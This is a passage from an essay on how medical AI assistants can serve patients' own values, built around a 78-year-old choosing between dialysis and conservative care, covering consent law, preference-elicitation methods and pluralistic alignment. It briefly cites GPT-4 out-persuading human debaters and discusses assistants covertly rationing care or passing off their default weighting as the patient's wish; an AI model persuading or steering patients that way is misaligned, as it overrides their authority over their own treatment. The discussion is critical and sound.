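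The four doctors behaved in recognisably different ways. The paternalistic one recommended removing the breast and pressed for prompt surgery. The informative one explained the treatments and their side effects, and the interpretive one first asked what mattered most in her life. The deliberative one discussed her priorities and suggested removing only the tumour, followed by radiation. However, he mostly offered her a choice of values and asked which appealed to her, so he was closer to the interpretive model than intended.

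The content of the advice changed along with its style. In the published excerpts, GPT-4's paternalistic doctor calls removing the breast the most definitive option and never mentions that women live just as long with the smaller operation and radiation. Emanuel and Emanuel's paternalistic doctor does mention this, and recommends the smaller operation. GPT-4 arguably followed the paternalistic model, in which the doctor selects which information to give. But a patient who asks for a firm recommendation has not asked for facts to be left out.

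GPT-4 also wrote the patient's lines. In the interpretive conversation, it made her a mother who wants to be there for her children, although the original case mentions none. The demonstration shows that a model can change its manner on request, but not that it can find out what a real person values. Zohny and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single case and no patients.

They also worry that people will choose a style that reinforces their habits. Someone who defers to experts may pick the paternalistic doctor and never have to think about what she wants, and someone with a false belief may pick the informative one and never have it challenged. Persuasion is a further risk, especially in the deliberative role. Zohny and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 raised the likelihood of someone changing their mind by 87% compared with a human debater who had the same personal information.

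### Sharing a decision

Most guidance now recommends shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient decide together. Charles, Gafni and Whelan, in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter* (1997), gave it four characteristics: at least two people take part, both share information, both work towards a consensus, and they agree on the treatment. In *Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* (1999), they divided the process into steps and noted that the approach may change during a conversation. *Creation of a new clinical framework* lists the steps as exchanging information, deliberating and deciding on the treatment. A patient might want a lot of information and help with deliberating, but prefer someone else to make the final choice.

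Requiring agreement is a problem because the 78-year-old and her nephrologist may never agree. *Premature consent and patient duties* reports the objection by Beauchamp and Childress, whose four principles clinicians learn, that only the patient can authorise treatment. That seems right about the last step, but it does not rule out sharing the other two.

*A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand and colleagues, 2017) turns the idea into a conversation that doctors can learn. In "team talk", an assistant following the model would tell the 78-year-old that she has a choice, offer support and ask about her goals. In "option talk", it would compare dialysis, a three-month trial and conservative care, including the chances of benefit and harm. In "decision talk", it would ask what matters most to her and help her reach a preference to take to her nephrologist. The conversation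 can move back and forth between the three. Elwyn and colleagues revised the model after consulting 19 specialists in the field, 153 people from interested groups and 316 doctors. Only seven of the 153 described themselves mainly as patients, and the consultation measured whether people liked the model, not whether it improved decisions.

Research with patients like her suggests that following the steps may not be enough. In *Asking the right questions*, Verberne, Stiggelbout and colleagues (2022) describe their earlier study of older people choosing between dialysis and conservative care at a clinic that started the discussions early and had an experienced team. Patients were satisfied overall, but some, especially those who chose dialysis, felt unprepared, overwhelmed or even forced to decide. Verberne and colleagues think doctors often begin with the treatments, which makes the decision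 about kidneys rather than the patient's life. They recommend agreeing on goals before listing options. By that standard, answer B should put its question before its description of the treatments.

### What the law leaves to whom

Courts have also had to decide whose values govern which part of medical advice. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (UK Supreme Court, 2015) concerned a diabetic woman whose obstetrician had not told her of the 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician did not tell such patients about the risk because she thought that, if told, most would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably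 attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

Under that test, no fixed percentage makes a risk material. Two extra weeks in hospital might matter little to some patients but a great deal to the 78-year-old. An assistant can list in advance the risks a reasonable person would find material, but it has to ask her questions to learn what is material to her. The judges let doctors withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but not to prevent a choice the doctor disagrees with. An assistant that cannot examine her has no good basis for using this exception.

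In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that a doctor decides which treatments are reasonable and may leave out the others, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgment. A man of 39 had died of a cardiac arrest after his cardiologist chose not to prescribe anti-inflammatory drugs, because he had no pain when she saw him and no clear diagnosis of inflammation around the heart. His family argued that she should have told him about the drugs, but the court disagreed. A doctor who properly narrows ten possible treatments to four must discuss all four, as well as the option of no treatment if that is reasonable.

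The word "reasonable" in this rule lets doctors' values back in. A nephrologist who thought conservative care unreasonable for a woman of 78 could leave it out if enough colleagues agreed, although guidelines that list it as reasonable would make the omission hard to defend. Developers should treat the rule as a minimum for doctors and let an assistant mention more, within limits, since the judges also worried about overwhelming patients with information. The range of options considered reasonable also varies from place to place. *Ethical challenges and moral conflicts in periviability prenatal counseling* (Bonaccorso, Nespoli and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for extremely premature babies, some settings routinely offer resuscitation from 22 weeks of pregnancy while others recommend comfort care up to 24 weeks.

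American law moved towards the patient's point of view earlier but less uniformly. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington based a doctor's duty to disclose on what the patient needs to know to choose. The states have since split roughly in half between that standard and one based on what a reasonable doctor would disclose. An assistant used nationwide would usually satisfy both by following the patient-based standard, which tends to require more disclosure.

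This assumes the patient has decision-making capacity. Clinicians usually test whether she can understand the information, appreciate that it applies to her, reason about the options and communicate a choice. They judge capacity for a specific decision at a specific time, and the law presumes adults have it. An unwise choice does not prove someone lacks it. Even if the 78-year-old decided in a bad week, as her daughter thinks, that alone would not justify overruling her. An assistant shouldn't treat refusal as a sign of incapacity, but if the patient seems unable to follow the conversation, it should suggest that a clinician assess her.

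If the patient loses capacity, a surrogate speaks for her, usually a relative or someone she has appointed. Under American law and ethics, surrogates should generally follow the patient's known instructions. If she left none that apply, they should use substituted judgment, which means choosing what she would have chosen. If nobody knows enough for that, they should choose what is in her best interests. In England and Wales, doctors must follow a valid and applicable advance refusal, and otherwise act in her best interests, taking her wishes and values into account.

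Patients have much more power to refuse treatment than to demand it. For disputed requests, the five critical-care societies whose 2015 statement separates "futile" from "potentially inappropriate" treatment also set out a procedure. When clinicians think a requested treatment is potentially inappropriate, they should:

1. bring in expert consultants to help negotiate an agreement
2. tell the surrogate how the process works
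3. get a second medical opinion
4. have a hospital committee review the case
5. offer to look for another hospital willing to take the patient
6. explain how to appeal outside the hospital, for example to a court
7. carry out the decision that results.

Neither the doctor nor the family can settle the dispute simply by insisting. If the daughter asked an assistant how to get her mother dialysis that an intensive-care team opposed, the assistant should explain this process instead of ruling on the request.

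### An allocation of authority

These models, laws and procedures suggest four parts of the advice, each with a different authority.

| Part of the advice | What governs it | In the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Evidence, including how uncertain it is | Survival and time in hospital under each plan |
| Acceptable range | The law and professional standards of the place | Dialysis, a three-month trial and conservative care are in; dialysis against her will is out |
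| Ranking within the range | The patient, or a surrogate following the standards above | She puts time at home ahead of some extra months |
| Harm to others and scarce resources | Public rules that apply to everyone | Who gets a dialysis place if there are too few |

The allocation changes how developers should read the four picks between answers A and B. The nephrologist's pick is useful evidence if it reflects what he knows about emergency starts, but he has no say in how much the patient's time at home is worth. The daughter's pick counts as far as it shows what her mother cares about. The ethicist's pick is about process. Only the patient's pick bears directly on the ranking, so the ranking is the part of the reward that should depend on whose values the answer serves. The facts should stay the same for everyone, and the range and public rules should stay the same for everyone in the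 same place.

A ranking of treatments can look factual even when it depends on a value judgment. Zohny and colleagues cite critics who accused Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life, of "machine paternalism". Developers can check for this problem by asking whether two people could agree on every number and still rank the options differently. If they could, the patient should decide the ranking.

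The public rules matter because an adviser can ration care without telling anyone. An assistant that steered older people away from dialysis to save places would enforce a policy that patients could not challenge and that no accountable body had adopted. If the 78-year-old wonders whether she should leave her place to someone younger, the assistant can tell her that the health service decides how to share places and that she does not have to resolve this herself.

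### Testing the allocation

She may type that she is tired of thinking about it and just wants to be told what to do. Elwyn and colleagues note that patients may want information without the whole responsibility for the decision, and the UK Supreme Court accepts that a patient may decline to hear about risks. She can therefore hand over the choice, but it should still follow her values. The assistant could ask her one or two short questions. If she answers that she would rather be at home than gain a few months, it could recommend conservative care for that reason and add that a different answer would have led to different advice. If she doesn't want to answer the questions, it should say that it can't tell which option suits her and suggest that she ask her nephrologist for a recommendation and his reasons. Picking an option by its own default weighting would be worse, because she would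 probably take the recommendation for medical fact.

Or suppose she says that her family makes such decisions together. Under the third row, she has the authority to decide, and she may use it by involving her daughter or by accepting whatever the family decides. The assistant should then address both of them, but only after she has had a chance to say in private that this is what she wants, which matters more because she has talked about being a burden. The allocation works less well if the daughter is typing and asks the assistant to help keep the prognosis from her mother. A patient can choose not to be told, but the assistant cannot know whether the mother has made that choice. The assistant can help the daughter plan a conversation in which someone asks her mother how much she wants to know.

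In a third case, a stroke leaves the woman unable to decide. She has left a written refusal of dialysis, but her daughter, now her surrogate, asks the doctors to start it. The daughter's role is to speak for her mother, and surrogates often guess patients' wishes wrongly even when they try, so the written refusal comes first. But the daughter may know something the document doesn't show, such as that her mother changed her mind last month. The refusal also may not apply if her mother had long-term dialysis in mind and the doctors are proposing a week of it for a kidney injury that could heal. The assistant should ask about both points and recommend an ethics consultation if the conflict remains.

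The hardest case is a patient with dementia who now seems to want what she once refused. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that her earlier, considered wishes should prevail. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied that carers owe more to the patient as she is now. Making the patient the authority does not settle which of her wishes counts, and developers should mark that question as contested.

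### When the assistant contradicts the doctor

An assistant that follows this allocation will sometimes disagree with the treating clinician. In *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, Xie, Liu and Liu (2026) expect such conflicts to become more common as patients bring advice based on their own records and wearable devices to appointments. In one of their hypothetical cases, an assistant suggests more insulin based on glucose readings, but the specialist advises against it because she knows of recent episodes of low blood sugar that the readings missed. They worry that some patients will trust the assistant over the doctor and come to harm, or will lose confidence in their care.

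Xie and colleagues propose that clinics sort such advice by risk. A doctor could deal with lifestyle tips in ordinary conversation. For riskier advice, such as a change of medication, the clinic would record what the assistant recommended, why the doctor accepted, changed or rejected it, any patient preference that affected the decision, and the final plan. Patients with signs of immediate danger would go straight to urgent care. Nobody has tested this proposal, but Xie and colleagues list things that researchers could measure, such as whether patients stop following a treatment plan after a disagreement.

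The allocation also lets us sort these conflicts by subject. Xie and colleagues also imagine an assistant telling someone with chronic kidney disease to take anti-inflammatory painkillers often, which can damage the kidneys further. That is a dispute about facts, and the doctor should check the patient's kidney function and correct the advice. If the assistant instead tells the 78-year-old that conservative care is a reasonable choice while her nephrologist recommends preparing for dialysis, the assistant and the nephrologist may agree on every fact. The assistant should then tell her that the nephrologist's recommendation gives more weight to the possible extra time, and suggest that she tell him how she feels about hospitals. It should also ask her whether he knows something about her health that she hasn't mentioned, since the specialist in the insulin case had such knowledge.

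### Abandonment and individualism

One objection is that leaving the ranking to the patient abandons her. Emanuel and Emanuel object in a similar way to writers who call a decision shared when the doctor supplies facts and the patient supplies values, which they consider the informative model under another name. The table above divides authority in much the same way, so the criticism applies if developers treat it as a script. A frightened 78-year-old woman gets little help from being shown three columns of figures and asked for her preference.

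She has authority over the ranking, but she doesn't have to work it out alone. An assistant can point out that two things she has said conflict, or ask whether she would feel the same if her nausea were under control. *Flourishing, Mental Health Professionals and the Role of Normative Dialogue* defends a similar approach for therapists, who can draw out a patient's values and reason with her about them without imposing their own or simply deferring to hers. The assistant should not press her to accept a particular answer. British guidance quoted in *Montgomery* lets doctors recommend an option but forbids them to pressure the patient to accept it, and that limit is more important for a system that can out-argue most people than it is for doctors.

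The other objection is that individual choice is an ideal of only some cultures. In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995) asked 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles who should decide about life support. About 65% of European Americans and 60% of African Americans said the patient, compared with 41% of Mexican Americans and 28% of Korean Americans, who more often preferred the family to decide. The survey is old, and many people in every group disagreed with their own majority. An assistant that guessed a person's wishes from her ethnicity would therefore often be wrong, and would do better to ask her.

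Letting her hand the decision to her family answers part of this objection, but it still treats the family's authority as something she grants. In some traditions the family has a say in its own right, and no neutral rule can satisfy both views. The allocation puts the individual first in one respect, by forbidding anyone to treat a woman who understands her situation and refuses. Local law can give relatives a larger formal role in other matters, such as who hears the prognosis first or who must be present when doctors discuss treatment.

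## Finding out what the patient values

The 78-year-old should decide how to rank dialysis, a three-month trial and conservative care, so an assistant helping her has to learn what her ranking depends on. She has said she would accept fewer months of life if she could spend them at home. She hasn't said how many fewer, or whether her answer would change if dialysis left her able to look after herself. Her nephrologist could guess from treating many patients like her, and an assistant could guess from her age and diagnoses, but research on such guesses suggests that both would often be wrong.

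### How well clinicians guess

At a kidney clinic in the southern United States, researchers asked 271 patients aged 60 or over to rank four goals: maintaining independence, staying alive, reducing pain and reducing other symptoms. Independence came first for 49% and staying alive for 35%. Each patient's clinician then guessed the patient's ranking. The clinicians got the top goal right 35% of the time, compared with the 49% they would have got right by guessing independence for every patient.

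The clinicians also misjudged the patients as a group. Their most common guess at a patient's top goal was staying alive, which they chose for 39% of patients, while they chose independence for only 35%. Their guesses for individual patients were roughly as accurate as chance. Assigning the same guesses to patients at random would have made about 34% of them correct.

The most often quoted figures come from breast cancer. *Patients' preferences matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) reports that doctors believed 71% of patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but only 59% did.

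These percentages come from *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (2010), whose surveys had on average only 17 patients and 21 clinicians each. An earlier abstract of what appears to be the same work, *Decision Making About Breast Cancer Treatment* (Lee, Levin and Sepucha, 2008), lists 14 clinicians and 15 patients for surgery, so the 71% and 7% are probably 10 clinicians and one patient. The patients were also survivors looking back. Everyone chose three items, so a "top priority" may have been any of the three.

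A larger study, *Association Between Surgery Preference and Receipt in Ductal Carcinoma In Situ*, gives a different impression. Before surgery, 316 women with a very early form of breast cancer rated their goals. The median rating for keeping the breast was 7 on an 11-point scale, and at least a quarter of the women gave it the maximum rating. The kidney study is better evidence of misjudgment because it compared each clinician's guess with that patient's answer, though it covered one clinic and 14 clinicians.

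*Quantified patient preferences for lifestyle intervention programs for diabetes prevention* notes that, for most conditions in earlier reviews, physicians underestimated how much a treatment's features affect patients' decisions. Verberne and colleagues cite studies in which nephrologists based recommendations mainly on biomedical factors, even when they ranked the patient's values as most important. Much of the problem seems to be that nobody finds out what the patient wants, since nephrologists do respond to wishes they know about. In a choice experiment on dialysis for elderly patients, their odds of recommending dialysis were 27.5 times as high if the patient was inclined towards it.

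Mulley and colleagues' *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012) calls the missing step a "preference diagnosis", an inference about what the patient would choose if she were fully informed. It advises doctors to set aside what they would want for themselves, form a provisional view from data on similar patients, and then revise it in conversation with the patient. It also distinguishes a preference for a treatment from a preference for an outcome. The 78-year-old has expressed both, since she wants conservative care and time at home. Her wish for time at home is more useful to an assistant because it would still apply if a new trial changed the estimates for either treatment.

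### Five ways to ask

Researchers have developed several methods of preference elicitation, which means finding out how a person trades one outcome against another.

| Method | What the person does | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Chooses between a certain state of health and a gamble on full health or death | A utility, usually from 0 to 1 |
| Time trade-off | Chooses between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in full health | A utility, usually from 0 to 1 |
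| Discrete choice experiment | Chooses repeatedly between treatments that differ in several features | A weight for each feature, and exchange rates between them |
| Best–worst scaling | Picks the most and least important items from short lists | A score for each item's importance |
| Value clarification | Thinks through what matters, using ratings, pros and cons, or conversation | A clearer view, often without a number |

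In a standard gamble, the woman would choose between living on with dialysis and an imagined treatment that either restores her to full health or kills her at once. The interviewer changes the treatment's chance of success until she has no preference between them. If that happens at 80%, life on dialysis has a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, where full health counts as 1 and death as 0. A weakness of the method is that her answer also depends on her attitude to risk. Someone who hates gambling will demand a higher chance of success, and so will seem to mind dialysis less.

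The time trade-off avoids the gamble. Suppose a person is indifferent between 10 years in a state of ill health and 7 years in full health. If u is the utility of the ill state and full health has a utility of 1, then 10 × u = 7 × 1, so u = 0.7. This calculation assumes that every year counts equally. If the person discounts later years by 5% a year, the same answer implies a utility of about 0.75.

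Ten years and full health are both unrealistic for the 78-year-old, so an assistant could ask her to compare 12 months on dialysis with a shorter time at home without it. If she finds it hard to choose when the shorter time is 9 months, a month on dialysis is worth 0.75 of a month at home to her. Dialysis would then have to lengthen her life by a third to be as good for her as going without it.

Discrete choice experiments measure how patients weigh several features of treatment at once. Patients choose between treatments whose benefits and harms the researchers vary, as *Patient Preferences for Longer or More Frequent In-Center Hemodialysis Regimens* describes. A logistic regression then estimates a weight for each feature, as ValuePrism estimated one for each value.

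An Australian team used this method with 105 people who had chronic kidney disease and a median age of 63. Each person answered 12 questions, which offered two forms of dialysis and a fixed alternative without dialysis. An extra year of life expectancy multiplied the odds of choosing dialysis by 1.84, while an extra hospital visit per week multiplied them by 0.70. The weights are the natural logarithms of these figures:

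ln(1.84) = 0.610 per year of life
ln(0.70) = −0.357 per weekly visit

Ignoring the minus sign, the ratio is 0.357/0.610 = 0.585 years, so on average these patients would give up about 7 months of life to make one fewer hospital visit a week and have that time at home. The researchers reported the same figure, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 10 months. The same method gives 15 months for one step less restriction on travel (odds ratio 0.47), which also matches their result.

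If the trade-off between visits and months of life stayed constant, three visits a week would be as bad as losing 21 months, much more than the five months that dialysis added for patients with many other illnesses in the British study. But the participants were younger than she is, and they chose dialysis in 90% of the questions, probably because it came with up to 15 years of life. The trade-off may not be constant either. In *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making*, 333 visitors to a Dutch fair for people aged 50 or over chose between hypothetical treatments, and longer life made a treatment more attractive only when the gain reached two years.

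Best–worst scaling questions are easier to answer. The woman sees short lists of goals and picks the most and least important in each. If "being at home" appears in six lists and she picks it as most important five times and least important never, its score is (5 − 0)/6 = 0.83. If "living longer" also appears in six lists and she picks it as most important once and least important twice, its score is (1 − 2)/6 = −0.17. The scores rank her goals but don't show how many months she would give up.

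Clarifying a patient's values can be as simple as asking a good question. Sepucha and Belkora (2010), in *Importance of Decision Quality in Breast Cancer Care*, suggest asking a patient how she feels about keeping her breast and how important it is to her to avoid radiation. For a dialysis decision, an assistant might ask the patient what an ordinary good day looks like and which parts of it they would least like to lose. Open questions can bring up goals missing from researchers' lists. When 224 frail older people with kidney disease set their own goals in *Goals of Frail Older People Living With Chronic Kidney Disease*, 42% of the 408 goals were about function and 21% about physical health.

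### What older kidney patients trade

Choice experiments with people of about her age suggest which questions an assistant should ask first. In *A choice experiment of older patients' preferences for kidney failure treatments*, 327 British patients with a median age of 77 needed dialysis to raise their chance of surviving two years by between 8 and 59 percentage points before they would accept it. In a review cited in that paper, 62% of patients survived two years with dialysis and 44% without it, an 18-point difference that might be enough for some patients but far too little for others.

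A related British experiment, *Family members of older patients considering treatment options for kidney failure* (2025), measured how much extra survival participants wanted in return for accepting two of the burdens. They wanted about 5 extra points of two-year survival for each additional treatment per week, and 14 points to accept a halving of their ability to do important activities. If these amounts can be added, three weekly sessions would require 15 points, or 29 if they also halved her ability to do important activities. The observed 18 points fall between the two. For someone with average preferences, the decision would therefore depend on whether dialysis would take away her independence, which is partly a question for the nephrologist.

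Schoot, van Til and colleagues (2025), in *Health Outcome Preferences and Trade-offs Among Older Adults With Advanced CKD*, found a different order of priorities among 85 patients with a mean age of 77. Fatigue had the most influence on their choices (26%), followed by life expectancy (23%), hospital admissions (20%), independence (16%) and hospital visits (15%). Independence ranked fourth here, although it came first in the American clinic. The method may partly explain this difference, because a feature's share of influence depends on how widely the questions vary it. Independence will seem unimportant if the questions compare a small loss of it with severe fatigue.

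Priorities also varied with age. Avoiding hospital admissions ranked first among patients aged 85 or over and last among those aged 65 to 74. The groups were small, and the 78-year-old belongs to neither. An assistant could use results like these to decide what to ask her about, but not to guess her answers.

### What decision aids achieve

A patient decision aid is a booklet, video or website that explains the options for a particular decision and usually includes an exercise to help patients work out what matters to them. Stacey and colleagues reviewed 209 trials with 107,698 participants for the 2024 update of their Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on knowledge tests marked out of 100, and were almost twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also 75% more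 likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, although only 21 trials measured this.

Regret was only 1.2 points lower out of 100 with a decision aid, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Regret often depends on how the treatment turns out, and even a well-informed patient can have a bad outcome. The result means that developers shouldn't use low regret as their main evidence that an assistant has understood patients' values.

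Patients often choose differently when they are better informed. In one trial that Sepucha and Belkora describe, 57% of women with early breast cancer chose chemotherapy after seeing their own risks with and without it, compared with 87% of those who had usual care. Information can raise or lower demand for a treatment. In a back pain study that Mulley and colleagues cite, better information lowered the share choosing surgery for a herniated disc from 47% to 32%, but raised it from 29% to 39% for spinal stenosis, which is less likely to improve without an operation. The evidence is weaker for their most dramatic example, a 40% fall in demand for prostate surgery, because it comes from an observational study, and the two later trials were small and pointed in opposite directions.

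A British trial compared three approaches to helping women choose a treatment for heavy menstrual bleeding: usual care, an information pack, and the pack plus an interview about their preferences. Kennedy and colleagues (2002) found that 48% of women had a hysterectomy after usual care, 48% after the pack alone, and 38% after the pack and interview. An assistant that clearly explains dialysis and conservative care but never asks the woman what she wants may leave out the step that would change her decision.

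### How answers can mislead

People give different answers when the same facts are worded differently. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked patients, doctors and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carried a risk of immediate death but gave better long-term survival. Overall, 18% chose radiation when told the chance of living, and 44% when told the chance of dying. An assistant can check for this framing effect by giving the numbers both ways. If the patient's choice changes, neither answer is a reliable guide yet.

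Sometimes a patient has no settled preference. Most of the patients in *Patient participation in palliative care decisions* came to their consultations without preferences about treatment and didn't seem to expect the decisions they would face. They formed preferences while talking to the staff. One can see that a preference is unsettled when two reasonable methods give different answers, or when the starting point affects the result. If an assistant begins a time trade-off at 11 months and works down, the woman may stop at 9, but if it begins at 2 months and works up, she may stop at 6. The three-month difference measures how much the procedure affected her answer.

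A preference that a patient forms in conversation can still be her own. In the interpretive model of the doctor's role, patients work out their values by talking about them. But this gives whoever asks the questions a good deal of influence, so an assistant should vary its starting points, repeat the patient's reasons back to her and invite her to correct them.

Preferences can also change over time. In *Measuring decision quality*, breast cancer survivors answered the same questions about their chemotherapy goals twice. The reliability of individual items ranged from 0.57 to 0.78, where 1 would mean that the differences between patients stayed the same, so a single rating is a rough measure. Choices between whole treatments seem more stable. Of 366 older patients in *Value-based evaluation of dialysis versus conservative care in older patients*, 15 switched from dialysis to conservative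 care and 4 the other way. Some patients may have kept their first plan because nobody asked them again, so their values may have changed even if their treatment didn't.

People often get used to conditions they dreaded, which is a particular problem for decisions about dialysis. Riis and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, had 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people record their moods several times a day for a week. The two groups' moods were similar, although the healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much worse. The 78-year-old may be making the same mistake, which is a good argument for her daughter's three-month trial.

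The evidence that people adapt to dialysis may be too optimistic, because patients who found it unbearable may have stopped or died before anyone could study them. In a Canadian survey of 584 people with kidney disease, about 60% regretted starting dialysis, and many had started it to satisfy a doctor or their family. An assistant could tell the woman that many people adapt better than they expect and that others regret starting, then ask whether this changes her view. It shouldn't replace her own prediction of life on dialysis with the average patient's experience.

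Many people also have trouble with the numbers. In the Australian choice experiment, only 75 of the 105 participants answered the practice questions correctly. Leaving out the other 30 made no significant difference to the average results, but a misunderstanding could make a large difference to the advice one of them receives. Researchers can detect such misunderstandings with a question in which one option is better in every respect, because anyone who picks the worse option has probably misread it. An assistant could give the woman with kidney failure counts with the same denominator, such as 62 and 44 people out of 100, and ask her to explain the difference in her own words.

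Critics of these methods object that they force people to set exchange rates between things they don't trade. Six of the Australian participants chose no dialysis in all 12 questions, so their answers can't be used to calculate a rate between months and hospital visits. Some may have been refusing to trade at all, which is a coherent position for someone who has decided how she wants to live. The objection is a good reason not to let a calculated utility overrule what a patient says, but the numbers are still useful for finding contradictions. If the woman says that time at home matters most but keeps choosing extra months in hospital, the assistant can point this out and ask which answer is closer to what she means.

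### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

If a stroke left the woman unable to decide, her daughter would usually have to work out what she would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients and surrogates answered the same hypothetical questions about treatment. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed her wishes with them beforehand.

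Family members can be wrong about what a patient wants, as the American clinicians were, even if relatives on average want no more treatment than patients do. In the British experiment with 157 pairs of patients and relatives, the two groups made similar trade-offs on average. In an Australian comparison, patients chose conservative care in 10% of the questions and caregivers in 3%, so the groups may differ somewhat.

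In 2014, the philosophers Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid called a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask many people what treatment they would want in various situations if they could no longer decide. A model would then predict an incapacitated patient's choice from characteristics such as age, sex and religion, and the surrogate would consider the prediction. The aid might also make the decision less distressing, since Wendler and Rid had found in an earlier review that at least a third of surrogates suffer emotionally from having to decide.

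Predicting what a patient would want is more plausible than it sounds because surrogates, who decide on a patient's behalf, are often wrong. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a single rule, that people want a treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. The rule predicted people's preferences correctly about 78% of the time, as often as surrogates did on the same scenarios.

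One objection is that a prediction from age and sex treats the woman as a member of a group, whereas respecting her means acting on her own reasons. Defenders reply that surrogates guess too, and that most people would rather get the treatment they would have wanted than have someone guess wrongly for better reasons. This reply is strongest if the patient agreed to the predictor while she could still decide, and weaker for people with unusual values, because a predictor based on group averages will tend to be wrong about them.

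Earp and colleagues (2024) try to meet this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They propose training a language model to estimate what a patient would choose, using her own material, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions. This could capture views that no demographic group shares, but it would need access to very private material. She may also have written little about dialysis, and a model can produce a fluent answer in her style with hardly any evidence behind it.

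Experiments with language models that imitate particular people have had mixed results. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) gave models transcripts of two-hour interviews. The models reproduced participants' answers to a general social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Peng and colleagues (2025) had much less success in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*. The correlation between a person's answers and the model's averaged about 0.2 across 164 outcomes. Both projects used surveys and short experiments, which are very different from decisions about life-sustaining treatment.

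A predictor might also present its own default as the woman's wish, since models in the ValuePrism tests usually gave the same recommendation even when the values in a case changed.

A fair test would record patients' choices while they can still speak, then compare how often the model, the patients' surrogates and a rule that always names the most common choice predict them correctly. The rule matters because if 75% of patients would refuse a treatment, a model that predicts refusal for everyone is right 75% of the time without using any information about the individual patient. Until a model passes such a test, its predictions are best used to prompt questions, such as whether a patient's daughter remembers her mother talking about a neighbour on dialysis.

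### When one more question is worth asking

The 78-year-old can speak for herself, but she is tired, and each question takes effort. Even ranking four goals distressed a few patients at the American clinic, where 6 of the 293 people researchers approached asked to skip it. An assistant therefore needs a way to judge whether another question is worth the trouble.

Suppose she would live 20 months with conservative care and 25 with dialysis. Let u be the number of months at home that she values as much as one month on dialysis. Conservative care is then worth 20 and dialysis 25u, so dialysis is better only if u is above 0.8. Suppose that, among patients like her, 60% mind dialysis only a little (u = 0.9) and 40% mind it a lot (u = 0.6).

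If the assistant has to advise without asking, dialysis is worth 25 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 19.5 on average. That is slightly less than the 20 for conservative care, so the assistant would suggest conservative care to everyone. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it can suggest dialysis to the first group, for whom it is worth 22.5, and conservative care to the second. The average then rises to 0.6 × 22.5 + 0.4 × 20 = 21.5, a gain equivalent to 1.5 months at home.

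Real answers are less reliable, so the gain is smaller. If 80% of patients in each group answer correctly, 56% will say they mind dialysis only a little (48% correctly and 8% incorrectly). Advising dialysis for them and conservative care for the rest gives 25 × (0.48 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.6) + 0.44 × 20 = 20.8.

| Share of answers that are correct | Average value in months at home | Gain from asking |
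|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 20.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 20.1 | 0.1 |

So improving a question can matter as much as asking it. Giving the patient the figures in both frames, or checking that she has understood them, might raise the share of correct answers from 60% to 80% and the gain from three days to more than three weeks.

Asking her how much she minds dialysis doesn't help if every plausible answer leads to the same advice. If dialysis added only a week, u would have to exceed 0.99 for dialysis to be the better choice, so conservative care would suit both groups. If it added five years, any u above 0.25 would favour dialysis. In either case, the assistant could give its advice and its reason without first asking her to compare months, and she would still make the decision.

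The assistant can use the same reasoning to choose its questions. It should ask early whether she would refuse dialysis even if it were no burden to her daughter, because her answer could change the advice. Asking whether she prefers morning or afternoon sessions is pointless while she is still deciding whether to have any. Some questions can wait, because most of the people who prepared for dialysis in the British trial never started it. If her kidneys get worse, the assistant should ask her again, since the likely gain in months and her view of dialysis may have changed.

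## Choosing how the assistant should answer

An assistant that knows what the 78-year-old values still has to decide how to handle the disagreement around her. It could set out every reasonable option, recommend the one that fits her values, or give the advice that one doctor or another might have given. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines these as three modes of pluralistic alignment, the attempt to build AI that serves people with different values instead of one averaged set of values. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) still uses these modes to organise its survey of 70 works.

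### Three definitions

Overton pluralism starts from what counts as a reasonable answer. An answer y to a question x is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. Designers may add restrictions, for instance on safety. The set of all reasonable answers is the Overton window, W(x), after the political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A model M has Overton pluralism if

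M(x) = W(x),

so it presents the whole set, as a list or as one answer that combines them.

In steerable pluralism, a model M takes an attribute a as well as the input x. The attribute can be a value, a school of thought or a group of people. The model is steerably pluralistic if its answer M(x, a) faithfully reflects a for every a in a chosen set A.

Distributional pluralism needs a reference population, G. For every possible answer y,

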